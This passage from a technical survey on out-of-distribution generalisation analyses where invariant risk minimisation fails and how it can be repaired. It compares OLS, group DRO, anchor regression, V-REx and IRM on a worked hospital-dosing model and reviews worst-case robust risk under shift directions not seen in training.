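The *invariant* features $z_c$ have the same distribution given the label in every environment. The $d_e$ *environmental* features $z_e$ have a different mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ in each environment. The observed input is a one-to-one function of $z_c$ and $z_e$ together, and the number of examples is unlimited, so there is no sampling error.

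If that function is linear, the result depends on the number of training environments $E$. When $E>d_e$, and barring coincidences, every non-trivial linear solution of the IRM constraint uses only the invariant features. When $E\le d_e$ and the environmental means are linearly independent, some linear representation that uses environmental features satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects a representation of this kind.

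For example, suppose two environmental features each have variance 1, and their means given $y=1$ are 2 and 1 in one hospital and 1 and 2 in another. Neither feature is invariant, but their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both hospitals, so IRM cannot distinguish it from a truly invariant feature. A third hospital where both means are 1 would show that the sum is not invariant, because its mean there would be 2. Each new environment removes one such combination, so removing them all takes more environments than there are environmental features.

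Environmental features can even predict much better than invariant ones during training. Suppose the classes are equally common and there is one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1. A classifier based on that feature alone is wrong 15.9% of the time, while one based only on the sum is wrong 1.7% of the time in both training hospitals. In a new hospital where the environmental means have the opposite sign, the second classifier is wrong 98.3% of the time. Photographs and patient records probably contain far more environmental features than a study has sites, so the condition $E>d_e$ is hard to meet.

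### The nonlinear case

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that when the input is a nonlinear function of the hidden features, a predictor can look invariant in training without being invariant elsewhere. They draw a ball around the environmental features of each training environment, large enough to contain almost all of its data. Their predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls, but uses all features and matches ERM outside them. The penalty is tiny because it depends only on the few training examples outside the balls. On those examples, the predictor has the lower risk of ERM.

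With 100 environmental features of variance 1, the construction can differ from the invariant predictor on as few as four training examples in a million. But data from a new environment may fall almost entirely outside the balls. With five training environments, the theorem guarantees that the predictor equals ERM on about 95% of new examples if the new mean is about 34 units from every training mean and its mirror image. This is 3.4 standard deviations per feature if the shift is spread evenly. If the relation between the environmental features and the label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on nearly all new examples.

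The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on the penalised objective, but not that training a neural network would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise them. The theorem still rules out a general guarantee that a low IRM penalty in training protects against distant environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to V-REx and similar penalties.

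### When IRMv1 finds the wrong invariance

IRMv1 can return the wrong predictor even when the training environments contain enough information. Kamath and colleagues show this with a two-bit version of Colored MNIST. The label $Y$, the shape $X_1$ and the colour $X_2$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees with the label 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% in the test environment.

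The full two-level problem has only two solutions here, the zero predictor and the intended $f=0.8X_1$. IRMv1's condition has more. Write $f=uX_1+vX_2$, and let $\rho=\mathbb E[X_1Y]=0.8$ and $\kappa_e=\mathbb E_e[X_2Y]$, which is 0.6 and 0.5 in training. The condition that prediction and residual have an average product of zero becomes

$$u^2+v^2-u\rho+v\,\kappa_e(2u\rho-1)=0.$$

This must hold for both values of $\kappa_e$, so the last term has to vanish. It vanishes if $v=0$, which gives the two solutions above, or if $u=1/(2\rho)$, which gives $v^2=\tfrac12-1/(4\rho^2)$. With $\rho=0.8$, the second case gives $u=0.625$ and $v=\pm0.33$. The solution with positive $v$ has the lowest training loss of all the solutions, so IRMv1 approaches it as $\lambda$ grows. The table shows half the mean squared error of each predictor.

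| Predictor | $u$ | $v$ | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 75% | Colour agrees 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, two-level problem | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, $\lambda\to\infty$ | 0.625 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

A stronger penalty therefore makes the model rely *more* on colour. Adding environments can change which solution has the lowest loss, but it cannot remove the extra solutions, because they satisfy the condition for every value of $\kappa_e$. The intended solution has the lowest loss only if, averaged over the training environments, colour disagrees with the label between about 29% and 71% of the time.

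The formula for $v^2$ gives extra solutions only if $\rho^2>\tfrac12$, which means that shape agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time. The original Colored MNIST did not reveal the problem because shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time in that task. V-REx avoids the problem in this example because the noise is the same in every environment, so $0.8X_1$ has the lowest risk among predictors with equal risks across environments.

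The failure was milder with neural networks trained on images. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method with random settings. On the original task, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, but the network with the lowest training objective did worse than predicting zero. On the task with 90% agreement, IRMv1 and ERM did about equally badly. IRMv1's failure became clearer with networks that process digit and colour separately, a design closer to the two-bit model.

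Even the two-level problem can select a poor predictor when several predictors are invariant. In another example from the same paper, $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ both satisfy the constraint in all environments. The first always has a loss of 0.47, while the loss of the second varies with the distribution of $X_2$. If the second has the lower loss in every training environment, IRM selects it, but its loss can rise to 0.50 in other environments. The difference is small, but the example shows that a constant conditional mean does not imply a constant risk.

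### Sensitivity to sampling

All these results assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, the measured relations differ slightly between environments even when the true ones are identical, so the zero predictor may be the only one that satisfies an exact constraint. Kamath and colleagues show this with three environments in which shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time and colour disagrees 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Solving IRMv1's condition exactly gives the intended predictor. When they change the shape figures to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% and the colour figures to 10.5%, 19.5% and 30.2%, as sampling error might, the exact solution becomes the zero predictor.

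IRMv1 with a moderate $\lambda$ tolerates such errors, but too large a $\lambda$ leads back to the zero predictor, and too small a $\lambda$ leads to ERM. In theory, $\lambda$ should grow with the sample size at a suitable rate, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it in practice. A validation set from the training environments is misleading on a task like Colored MNIST, because predictors that use colour score better on it.

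### Repairs

More environments help in the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, but only if they differ in relevant ways. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a spurious feature can look invariant when the relevant nuisance factors do not vary between environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to shortcuts in text classification, likewise states that IRM depends on spurious correlations varying between training environments. For example, data from ten hospitals that all use the same sepsis protocol cannot show whether a model relies on that protocol. In the two-bit model, even infinitely many environments may not rule out IRMv1's extra solutions.

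Another repair adds an *information bottleneck* to IRM, which limits how much information the features can carry. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a library for testing robustness to changes between data sources, describes the version by Ahuja and colleagues (2021). It addresses the case where the invariant features determine the label completely. The conditional mean of the label given *all* features is then also invariant, so IRM's constraint does not exclude the spurious ones. The bottleneck favours representations that carry less information, so it can remove features that add nothing to the prediction. The toolkit paper also cites a 2024 study in which this version gave consistent calibration across sources, meaning that predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies about equally well in each. The bottleneck helps less when spurious features improve prediction in training,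 as colour does in Colored MNIST.

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, replace the variance penalty in V-REx with its square root, the standard deviation, and derive a rule for choosing the penalty's weight. The resulting objective has the same form as the quantile objective $\mu_f+z_\alpha\sigma_f$ of the previous section. They report that it finds an invariant predictor under certain conditions. However, the standard deviation is zero exactly when the variance is, so unequal noise between environments also leads this method to the wrong predictor when the penalty is strong.

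Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, penalise the variance of the risk's gradients across environments. IRM requires each gradient to be zero, which rules out the causal predictor under hidden confounding. Requiring only that the gradients be equal, as in DRIG, does not rule it out. In their simulation with true coefficients of 0 and 1, their method estimated 0.01 and 0.95, while IRM estimated 0.75 and $-0.76$.

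Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that IRM helps when the correlation between a feature and the label changes, but not when new feature values appear, as when a model trained on cartoons is tested on sketches. For each environment, their method finds the single small perturbation that most raises the loss when added to every image, then trains on the perturbed images. This perturbation tends to capture what the images have in common, such as a grassy background. In a test with randomly swapped backgrounds, the method's accuracy was 72.6%, slightly above ERM's 71.9%.

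It is still unclear whether the repairs work outside the examples that motivated them. The toolkit paper describes IRM's advantage in practice as limited and dependent on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is. It cites a study of natural language inference in which IRM improved little on ERM. *RMBRec* (2026) compared three penalties in a recommender system that treats different types of user behaviour as environments. V-REx's variance penalty did best overall, which the paper attributes to more stable training than with IRMv1's gradient penalty. This result supports V-REx for this kind of data, but it is little evidence about hospitals, where the noise in the outcome may differ.

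## One small model under several kinds of shift

The methods are easiest to compare on a single set of data. The dosing model of Rothenhäusler and colleagues needs one change for this purpose. With hospitals only at $A=-1$ and $A=1$, every coefficient has the same risk in both, so group DRO, V-REx and IRM all return the OLS fit. A third hospital with average dosing, $A=0$, breaks the tie. The model is then

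$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y,$$

where $H$, $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ are independent standard normal variables and $A$ is $-1$, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The predictor is $bX$, without an intercept. The calculations for this model are the author's own.

### Five methods, five coefficients

The error of the predictor is $Y-bX=(1-b)(A+\varepsilon_X)+(3-b)H+\varepsilon_Y$. In a hospital with $A=t$, the mean squared error is therefore

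$$R_t(b)=(1-b)^2(t^2+1)+(3-b)^2+1.$$

Each method combines the three training risks differently:

- OLS minimises their average. The average of $t^2$ over the hospitals is $2/3$, so the derivative is zero when $\tfrac53(1-b)+(3-b)=0$, which gives $b=1.75$.
- Group DRO minimises the risk at $A=\pm1$, since it is at least as high as the risk at $A=0$ for every $b$. The condition $2(1-b)+(3-b)=0$ gives $b=5/3\approx1.67$.
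- Anchor regression with $\gamma=7.5$ replaces the average of $2/3$ by $7.5\times\tfrac23=5$, so it covers shifts up to $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. The solution is $b=9/7\approx1.29$.
- V-REx with a very strong penalty requires equal risks. The risks at $A=0$ and $A=\pm1$ differ by $(1-b)^2$, so $b$ must be 1, the causal coefficient.
- IRM requires one coefficient that is optimal in every hospital. The best slope in a hospital is $\mathbb E[XY]/\mathbb E[X^2]=(A^2+4)/(A^2+2)$, which is 2 at $A=0$ and $5/3$ at $A=\pm1$. Only $b=0$ satisfies the constraint.

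Hidden confounding makes IRM fail here. Without the term $2H$ in the equation for $Y$, the best slope would be 1 in every hospital.

V-REx approaches its limit of $b=1$ slowly as the penalty weight $\beta$ grows, because the variance of the three risks, $\tfrac29(1-b)^4$, is very flat near $b=1$. Even $\beta=1{,}000$ gives $b=1.21$. The extrapolation in MM-REx corresponds to a real hospital in this model, because the risk is linear in $t^2$. With $\eta=4$, it minimises exactly the risk at $t=\sqrt5$, so it returns the same coefficient as anchor regression.

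### Shifts in dosing and in severity

The table gives the mean squared error in a new hospital. The first three error columns cover a dosing shift $t$. The last covers a hospital with average dosing where patients' severity is higher by $s=2$.

| Method | $b$ | $t=0$ | $t=3$ | $t=5$ | $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1.75 | 3.13 | 8.19 | 17.19 | 9.38 |
| Group DRO | 1.67 | 3.22 | 7.22 | 14.33 | 10.33 |
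| Anchor regression, $\gamma=7.5$ | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.76 | 6.06 | 15.78 |
| V-REx, $\beta\to\infty$ | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 21.00 |
| IRM | 0 | 11.00 | 20.00 | 36.00 | 47.00 |

Anchor regression has a lower error than OLS once the dosing shift exceeds about 1.36. It still has the lowest error of the five methods at $t=3$, which is beyond the range its theorem covers, but V-REx has a lower error above about 3.46. Group DRO stays close to OLS throughout, because it optimises only for the largest shift in training.

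When $H$ shifts by $s$ at average dosing, the error is

$$(3-b)^2(1+s^2)+(1-b)^2+1.$$

Ranking the four nonzero coefficients by error gives the reverse order at $s=2$ from the order at $t=5$. Predictions with a larger coefficient follow a change in severity more closely, as they did in the earlier example where the anchor acted on the hidden variable. OLS has the lowest error of the five at every $s$, although it was not designed for this shift either.

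The training hospitals do not differ in severity, so the data contain no information about this direction, a problem discussed in the next section. If $A$ acted on severity instead of dosing, anchor regression would give 2.71 and V-REx would give 3, and both would do well at $s=2$.

When the two shifts occur together, their effects on mean squared error do not simply add up, so testing a model under each shift separately would not show how they combine. The mean error under both shifts is $(1-b)t+(3-b)s$. In a hospital with $t=3$ and $s=2$, the two terms nearly cancel for OLS, which has a mean squared error of 3.19, compared with 21 for V-REx. With $t=3$ and $s=-2$, the terms reinforce each other for OLS and its error rises to 25.69, while the error of V-REx stays at 21.

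### Noise in one hospital

Suppose the laboratory at the hospital with $A=0$ uses an older instrument, which adds noise of variance 1 to the recorded outcomes. The risk there becomes $(1-b)^2+(3-b)^2+2$. For $b$ between 0 and 2, this exceeds the risk in the other two hospitals, so group DRO now minimises it and moves to $b=2$, where all three risks equal 4. Strongly penalised V-REx requires equal risks, which means $(1-b)^2=1$. This holds at $b=0$ and $b=2$, and V-REx selects $b=2$ because the risk is lower there.

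The extra noise does not change the OLS and anchor regression estimates, because it only adds a constant to their objectives. The IRM estimate does not change either, since the best slopes stay the same. Minimax regret would give $b=1.82$ with or without the noise.

In a new hospital with ordinary noise and $t=3$, group DRO and V-REx now have an error of 12, compared with 8.19 for OLS. For V-REx this is an increase from 5. If the extra variance is $v$, V-REx chooses $b=1+\sqrt v$, whereas group DRO never goes beyond $b=2$. At $v=4$, V-REx chooses $b=3$ and has a risk of 9 in all three hospitals, although $b=2$ would give risks of 7 and 4. If the hospitals at $A=\pm1$ had the older instruments instead, neither method's choice of $b$ would change.

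Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, found a similar failure with images. They made two versions of Colored MNIST. In both, some digits have noisier labels than others, and in the second, the mix of digits also differs between environments. In a simplified form of the first version, V-REx's penalty was zero for a predictor that used only the digit. In the second version, the digit predictor had a penalty of 0.0011 and a colour predictor had 0.0004, so the penalty favoured colour. On the images themselves, V-REx's test accuracy fell from 67.4% on the first version to 58.2% on the second.

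Their remedy weights each example's loss by how common its invariant features are in the other environment, so that the penalty compares similar examples. Its accuracy was 75.1% and 74.7%. All these models used validation data from the test environment. The remedy would not help with the old laboratory instrument in the dosing example, because it assumes that the outcome has the same distribution given the invariant features in every environment, and patients with the same dose have noisier outcomes in one hospital than in the others.

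### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Nobody can write down the equations for image data, so researchers have looked for measurable properties of a shift that might predict which method works. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two. *Diversity shift* means that some features appear in only one of the two datasets, as when a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches. *Correlation shift* means that the same features occur in both datasets but relate differently to the label, as colour does in Colored MNIST.

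Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions of the features $z$ that do not determine the label. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of values that only one of the two distributions contains, and $\mathcal T$ the set that both contain. The two measures are

$$D_{\mathrm{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

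Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. If two colours are equally common, and colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test data, the correlation shift is 0.8 and the diversity shift is 0. Ye and colleagues estimate both measures by training a network to tell which dataset an example comes from, then comparing the distributions of the features it has learned. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) relates diversity shift to covariate shift, and correlation shift to a change in a latent variable connected with both the features and the label.

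In the dosing model, the boundary between the two kinds of shift is not sharp. Normal distributions have positive density everywhere, so formally no dosing shift is a diversity shift. At $t=10$, however, the old and new doses would hardly overlap in a sample, so the estimated shift would be mostly diversity shift.

Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other algorithms on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. The table shows accuracy in per cent. A method scores $+1$ for each dataset where its accuracy is above ERM's margin of error and $-1$ for each where it is below, and the last two columns give the totals.

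| Method | Diversity shift, average | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Score, diversity | Score, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Group DRO | 68.9 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 | −1 | +1 |
| V-REx | 70.0 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 | −1 | +1 |
| IRM | 70.3 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 | −1 | 0 |

None of the algorithms beat ERM on both kinds of shift. The positive scores of group DRO and V-REx come entirely from Colored MNIST. On CelebA and NICO, which contain real photographs, neither differs from ERM by more than the margin of error. The benchmark also used data from the test environment to select models for Colored MNIST and CelebA, so its results on both are optimistic. It therefore supports matching a method to the kind of shift, but offers little evidence that V-REx or group DRO handles correlation shift in realistic images.

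Anchor regression was not among the algorithms. Its penalty would probably not help on Colored MNIST. Red and green are about equally common in every environment, so a classifier based only on colour has about the same mean residual in all of them.

### Matching the constraint to the causal graph

*Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) gives a theoretical reason for such mixed results. It considers a spurious attribute, such as colour, lighting or hospital, that affects the input but does not cause the label. The features that do cause the label satisfy different independence conditions depending on why the attribute and the label are related.

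| Relation between attribute and label | Condition that the causal features satisfy |
|---|---|
| None | Independent of the attribute, with or without conditioning on the label |
| The label influences the attribute | Independent of the attribute *given the label* |
| A common cause influences both | Independent of the attribute, but in general not given the label |
| The selection of the data links them | Independent of the attribute *given the label* |

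If the label determines a digit's colour, the shape is related to the colour through the label, so a penalty that makes the features independent of colour removes information about the shape. Among digits with the same label, shape and colour are independent. If instead a common cause influences both the label and the colour, shape and colour start out independent, but conditioning on the label, which the shape also influences, makes them dependent.

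A training penalty that always imposes the same condition is therefore wrong for at least one row of the table. Kaur and colleagues prove that for any such penalty, some dataset exists on which the resulting predictor cannot have the same risk under all shifts. If the mix of causal features also differs between environments, only the conditions applied *within* each environment remain valid.

Their method, CACM, applies the penalty that matches the type of relation the user specifies. In one test, a model classified toy objects in photographs whose lighting depended on the object's category. Requiring independence from lighting gave 72.7% accuracy. Conditioning on the environment raised this to 76.2%, conditioning on the label to 79.7%, and conditioning on both, as the graph implies, to 85.4%.

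Several attributes can shift at once. On a version of MNIST with both coloured and rotated digits, CACM reached 54.1% accuracy, compared with 25.2% for ERM, 25.3% for group DRO, 23.3% for V-REx and 39.6% for IRM. When Kaur and colleagues swapped the roles of the two attributes in a similar task with toy objects, CACM's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.1%, close to ERM's 64.0%.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because CACM uses the attributes as additional information. The baselines' results also depend heavily on the set-up. On digits with only colour shift, V-REx reached 30.3% here but 56.3% in the experiments of Ye and colleagues, and IRM reached 50.0% here but 60.2% in theirs, although both teams selected models with data from the test distribution. The comparison between the four penalties on the toy objects is better evidence, because the penalties differ only in the condition they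 impose.

The theory also assumes that the input contains all the causes of the label. The dosing model violates this assumption because nobody recorded severity, which is one of those causes.

### When to keep a spurious covariate

If a cause is missing from the data, a covariate that does not affect the outcome may stand in for it. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study when such a *proxy* helps. In their example, $C_2$ is a recorded cause, $C_1$ an unrecorded one, and $X$ the proxy:

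$$Y=C_1+C_2+\varepsilon_Y,\qquad X=C_1-C_2+\varepsilon_X.$$

All variables on the right have variance 1. When the training data contain no shifts, using the proxy $X$ as well as $C_2$ reduces the mean squared error from 2 to 1.5. If the mean of $C_1$ shifts by 2, the error rises by 4 without $X$ and by only 1 with it. But if a new environment adds noise to $X$ with variance above 2, the model without $X$ has the lower error, so no fixed choice of covariates is best for both shifts.

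Their method makes the choice separately for each environment:

1. Fit one predictor for each subset of the covariates on the pooled training data.
2. Summarise the covariates in each training environment, for example by their standard deviations and correlations.
3. Learn a rule that selects a subset from this summary so as to minimise the average error over the training environments.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled data and use the predictor that the rule selects.

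The rule can learn when to drop a proxy only if some training environments disrupt that proxy. Two shifts can also change the distribution of the covariates in exactly the same way but have opposite effects on how informative the proxy is. For example, extra noise in $C_1$ makes the proxy more informative, while extra noise in $X$ makes it less informative.

The dosing model has the same problem. A dosing shift of 2 and a severity shift of 2 both give doses with mean 2 and variance 2. The best coefficient is 1.33 under the dosing shift and 2.67 under the severity shift, but we cannot distinguish the shifts from unlabelled records, however many we have. We could distinguish them by measuring some outcomes, because the average outcome rises by 2 under the dosing shift and by 6 under the severity shift.

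Zuo and Wang tested the method on bicycle rentals, with each of 730 days as an environment and weather as the covariates. Its mean squared error on held-out days was 33.78, compared with 35.08 for OLS and 35.10 for anchor regression. Cross-validation set $\gamma=1$ every time, so anchor regression used no extra penalty. A method that keeps only invariant covariates found none and had an error of 47.44. A regression whose coefficients all depend on the day's weather summary had the lowest error, 30.37.

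On census incomes, with states as environments, the errors were 0.6140 for the adaptive choice, 0.6153 for anchor regression and 0.6165 for OLS. These differences are small relative to the variation between test folds. The more flexible regression had an error of 0.6134 with a learned summary. With a simpler fixed summary, its error in Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.78 for OLS, because Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states.

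Sometimes the causal relation itself changes, as in the earlier example of a hospital where the drug is twice as potent. There, OLS has an error of 6.13, anchor regression 8.88 and V-REx 11. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address such cases by training a classifier for each source environment and giving more weight to environments whose background characteristics, or style, resemble those of the new one. They report higher accuracy on satellite and wildlife images. Their guarantee requires environments with similar styles to have similar prediction rules, so it would not apply to two hospitals with similar records but drugs of different potency.

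### Which method for which shift

In the table below, "proven" means that a theorem or exact calculation covers the case under the stated conditions. "Plausible" means that examples or experiments support the method, but it has no general guarantee. "Fails" means that a clear counterexample exists.

| Shift | ERM / OLS | Group DRO | Anchor regression | V-REx | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New proportions of the training groups | Fails for rare groups | Proven | Proven for linear models if $\gamma$ is large enough | Proven if the training risks are exactly equal | Plausible |
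| Larger shift in a direction seen in training | Fails | Fails | Proven for linear models, up to the size that $\gamma$ sets | Plausible; proven for some linear models with equal noise | Fails with a hidden confounder |
| Shift in a hidden cause that did not vary in training | Fails, but has the lowest error in the dosing model | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Outcome noise that differs between training environments | Proven: coefficient does not move | Fails | Proven: coefficient does not move | Fails | Proven: coefficient does not move |
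| Changed correlation between an attribute and the label | Fails | Proven if the groups combine attribute and label | Fails if mean residuals do not differ | Plausible; clear gain only on Colored MNIST | Plausible; clear gain only on Colored MNIST |
| New covariate values, same relation to the outcome | Plausible | Plausible, but no overall gain over ERM in OoD-Bench | Plausible for linear models | Plausible, but no overall gain over ERM in OoD-Bench | Plausible, but no overall gain over ERM in OoD-Bench |
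| Changed effect of a covariate on the outcome | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

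## Shift directions absent from the training environments

In the dosing model, the errors under a severity shift depend on coefficients that the data from the training hospitals do not determine. If one unit of severity raises the dose by $a$ and the blood value directly by $c$, instead of by 1 and 2, and the other noise terms have variances $2-a^2$ and $5-c^2$, then dose and blood value have the same joint distribution in every training hospital as in the original model whenever $ac=2$. But under a severity shift of 2, the causal predictor's error is $5+4c^2$, which ranges from 13 to 25 (21 in the original model). The range for OLS is 3.6 to 12.9, and data from more patients at the same hospitals would not narrow either range.

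### Models that fit the same training data

Kostin and colleagues study this problem for shifts in the covariates. In environment $e$,

$$X=A_e+\eta,\qquad Y=X^\top\beta+\xi,$$

where the shift $A_e$ is independent of the noise $(\eta,\xi)$, and the noise has the same distribution everywhere. Hidden confounding may make $\eta$ and $\xi$ correlated. One training environment, the reference, has no shift. The model excludes shifts that act directly on the outcome or on a hidden confounder, such as the severity shift above.

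Let $\mathcal S$ be the span of the training shifts, which contains every direction in which their means or variances differ from zero. Take any vector $\alpha$ orthogonal to $\mathcal S$. In training, $\alpha^\top A_e=0$, so $\alpha^\top X=\alpha^\top\eta$ and

$$Y=X^\top\beta+\xi=X^\top(\beta+\alpha)+(\xi-\alpha^\top\eta).$$

The coefficients $\beta+\alpha$ with noise $\xi-\alpha^\top\eta$ therefore produce the same data as $\beta$ with noise $\xi$ in every training environment. In a new environment where $\alpha^\top A$ is not zero, the two models predict different outcomes. The training data do determine the component of $\beta$ along $\mathcal S$, because $\mathbb E[XY]$ in environment $e$ differs from its value in the reference environment by $\mathbb E[A_eA_e^\top]\beta$.

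If environments differ only in their means, each environment besides the reference adds at most one direction to the span of the training shifts. A study with nine hospitals and 50 covariates covers at most eight of the 50 directions. IRM requires more environments than environmental features for a similar reason. Shifts in variance, which DRIG uses, can cover more directions per environment.

For an example, add a second drug to the three-hospital dosing model. Doctors in every training hospital set its dose according to a symptom $G$ that nobody records, with mean 0 and variance 1. A new hospital may add $A_2$ to this dose:

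$$X_2=A_2+G,\qquad Y=X_1+2H+\theta X_2+(1-\theta)G+\varepsilon_Y.$$

In training $A_2=0$, so the terms in $X_2$ and $G$ add up to $X_2$ for every $\theta$. In the training data, one more unit of the second drug goes with a blood value one unit higher. The drug may cause all of this difference ($\theta=1$) or none of it ($\theta=0$). It may also lower the blood value by 2 per unit, if doctors give each extra unit to patients whose values would otherwise be 3 higher ($\theta=-2$). If a new hospital gives everyone two extra units, the average blood value rises by 2, stays the same or falls by 4, respectively.

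### A second supremum

Kostin and colleagues describe the possible test shifts by an upper bound on their second moments,

$$\mathbb E[AA^\top]\preceq\gamma M+\gamma'\,UU^\top.$$

The matrix $M$ covers directions inside $\mathcal S$, and the orthonormal columns of $U$ are directions outside it. The factors $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ set the squared size of the seen and unseen shifts. For given model parameters, the *robust risk* of a predictor is its highest risk over all these shifts. If $\gamma'=0$, every model that fits the training data gives a predictor the same robust risk. Anchor regression relies on this to minimise the robust risk without knowing all of $\beta$.

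If $\gamma'>0$, different models give different robust risks, and the data cannot show which one is right. The *worst-case robust risk* therefore takes a second supremum:

$$\mathfrak R(b)=\sup_{\vartheta\in\Theta_{\mathrm{eq}}}\ \sup_{A}\ \mathbb E_{\vartheta,A}\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big].$$

Here $\vartheta$ stands for the coefficients and the noise covariance, $\Theta_{\mathrm{eq}}$ is the set of all $\vartheta$ that fit the training distributions, and $A$ ranges over the allowed shifts. Without another assumption, $\mathfrak R(b)$ is infinite because $\alpha$ can be arbitrarily long. Kostin and colleagues assume that the coefficient vector $\beta$ has length at most $C$. Its unknown part then has length at most $C_{\ker}=\sqrt{C^2-\|\beta_{\mathcal S}\|^2}$, where $\beta_{\mathcal S}$ is the known part.

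Their Theorem 3.1 then gives

$$\mathfrak R(b)=\gamma'\big(C_{\ker}+\|U^\top b\|\big)^2+\gamma\,(\beta_{\mathcal S}-b)^\top M(\beta_{\mathcal S}-b)+R_0(b).$$

The last term is the risk in the reference environment. The middle term is the increase due to shifts in seen directions, which a predictor avoids by matching the causal coefficients in those directions. The first term is the increase due to shifts in new directions. It is large if the predictor relies on these directions, because the true coefficients there might have the opposite sign. A predictor that ignores them still has an increase of $\gamma'C_{\ker}^2$, since the outcome itself may respond to the shift.

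With shifts only in seen directions, the lowest attainable worst-case risk levels off as $\gamma$ grows, because the predictor $\beta_{\mathcal S}$ has the same risk at any $\gamma$. With new directions, it grows linearly in $\gamma'$, and no algorithm can prevent this. Once $\gamma'$ is large enough, the best predictor satisfies $U^\top b=0$, and its worst-case risk is

$$\gamma'C_{\ker}^2+\min_{U^\top b=0}\Big\{\gamma\,(\beta_{\mathcal S}-b)^\top M(\beta_{\mathcal S}-b)+R_0(b)\Big\}.$$

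This formula holds at least for $\gamma'\ge(\kappa+1)\,\|U^\top c\|/C_{\ker}$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number of the covariance of $\eta$, and $c$ is the covariance between $\eta$ and the residual $Y-X^\top\beta_{\mathcal S}$ in the reference environment. For smaller new shifts, the best predictor still uses the new directions to some extent.

In the two-drug example, suppose medical knowledge limits $\theta$ to $[-2,2]$, so $C_{\ker}=2$. The second drug then adds $\gamma'(2+|b_2|)^2+(1-b_2)^2$ to the worst-case risk, where $b_2$ is its coefficient in the predictor. OLS and anchor regression both choose $b_2=1$.

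| Added worst-case risk | $\gamma'=0$ | $\gamma'=0.25$ | $\gamma'=1$ | $\gamma'=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS and anchor regression, $b_2=1$ | 0 | 2.25 | 9 | 36 |
| Second drug ignored, $b_2=0$ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| Best choice of $b_2$ | 0 (at $b_2=1$) | 1.8 (at $b_2=0.4$) | 5 (at $b_2=0$) | 17 (at $b_2=0$) |

The best predictor ignores the second drug entirely when $\gamma'$ is at least 0.5. If the drug does raise the blood value by 1, ignoring it adds 5 to the error at a dose shift of 2, while using $b_2=1$ adds nothing.

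### Estimating the predictor

With real data, the user has to estimate the span and the known part of $\beta$:

1. Compare the second moments of the covariates in each environment with those in the reference to estimate $\mathcal S$.
2. Fit anchor regression or DRIG with $\gamma\to\infty$ and project the coefficients onto the estimated span, which gives $\beta_{\mathcal S}$.
3. Choose $M$, $U$, $\gamma$, $\gamma'$ and $C$. If nothing is known about the new shifts, $U$ can cover every direction orthogonal to the span.
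4. Minimise the formula for $\mathfrak R(b)$ over $b$, with the average squared error in the reference environment in place of $R_0(b)$.

Kostin and colleagues prove that the estimated predictor converges to the right one if the estimates of $\beta_{\mathcal S}$, $M$ and $UU^\top$ converge to their true values. The span of the shifted directions is hard to estimate because, in a finite sample, all covariates differ a little between hospitals by chance, so every direction can seem to have shifted. The user must know the number of shifted directions or discard the small differences. The value of $C$ has to come from outside the data, and it depends on the units, since recording a dose in grams instead of milligrams multiplies its coefficient by 1,000.

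Unlabelled records from the new hospital can show how its covariates have shifted, which helps to set $M$ and $U$, but they cannot determine $\theta$. Kostin and colleagues suggest using the worst-case calculation to decide which intervention to carry out next. In the two-drug example, a single training hospital with a different dosing policy for the second drug would be enough to determine $\theta$.

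### Anchor regression and OLS under new shifts

A corollary of Theorem 3.1 compares existing methods with the best attainable risk. The worst-case robust risk of any fixed predictor grows with slope $(C_{\ker}+\|U^\top b\|)^2$ in $\gamma'$. The risks of anchor regression and pooled OLS both have this form, with different constants that depend on $\gamma$. The best attainable slope for large new shifts is $C_{\ker}^2$. Anchor regression is close to optimal only when the new shifts are very small.

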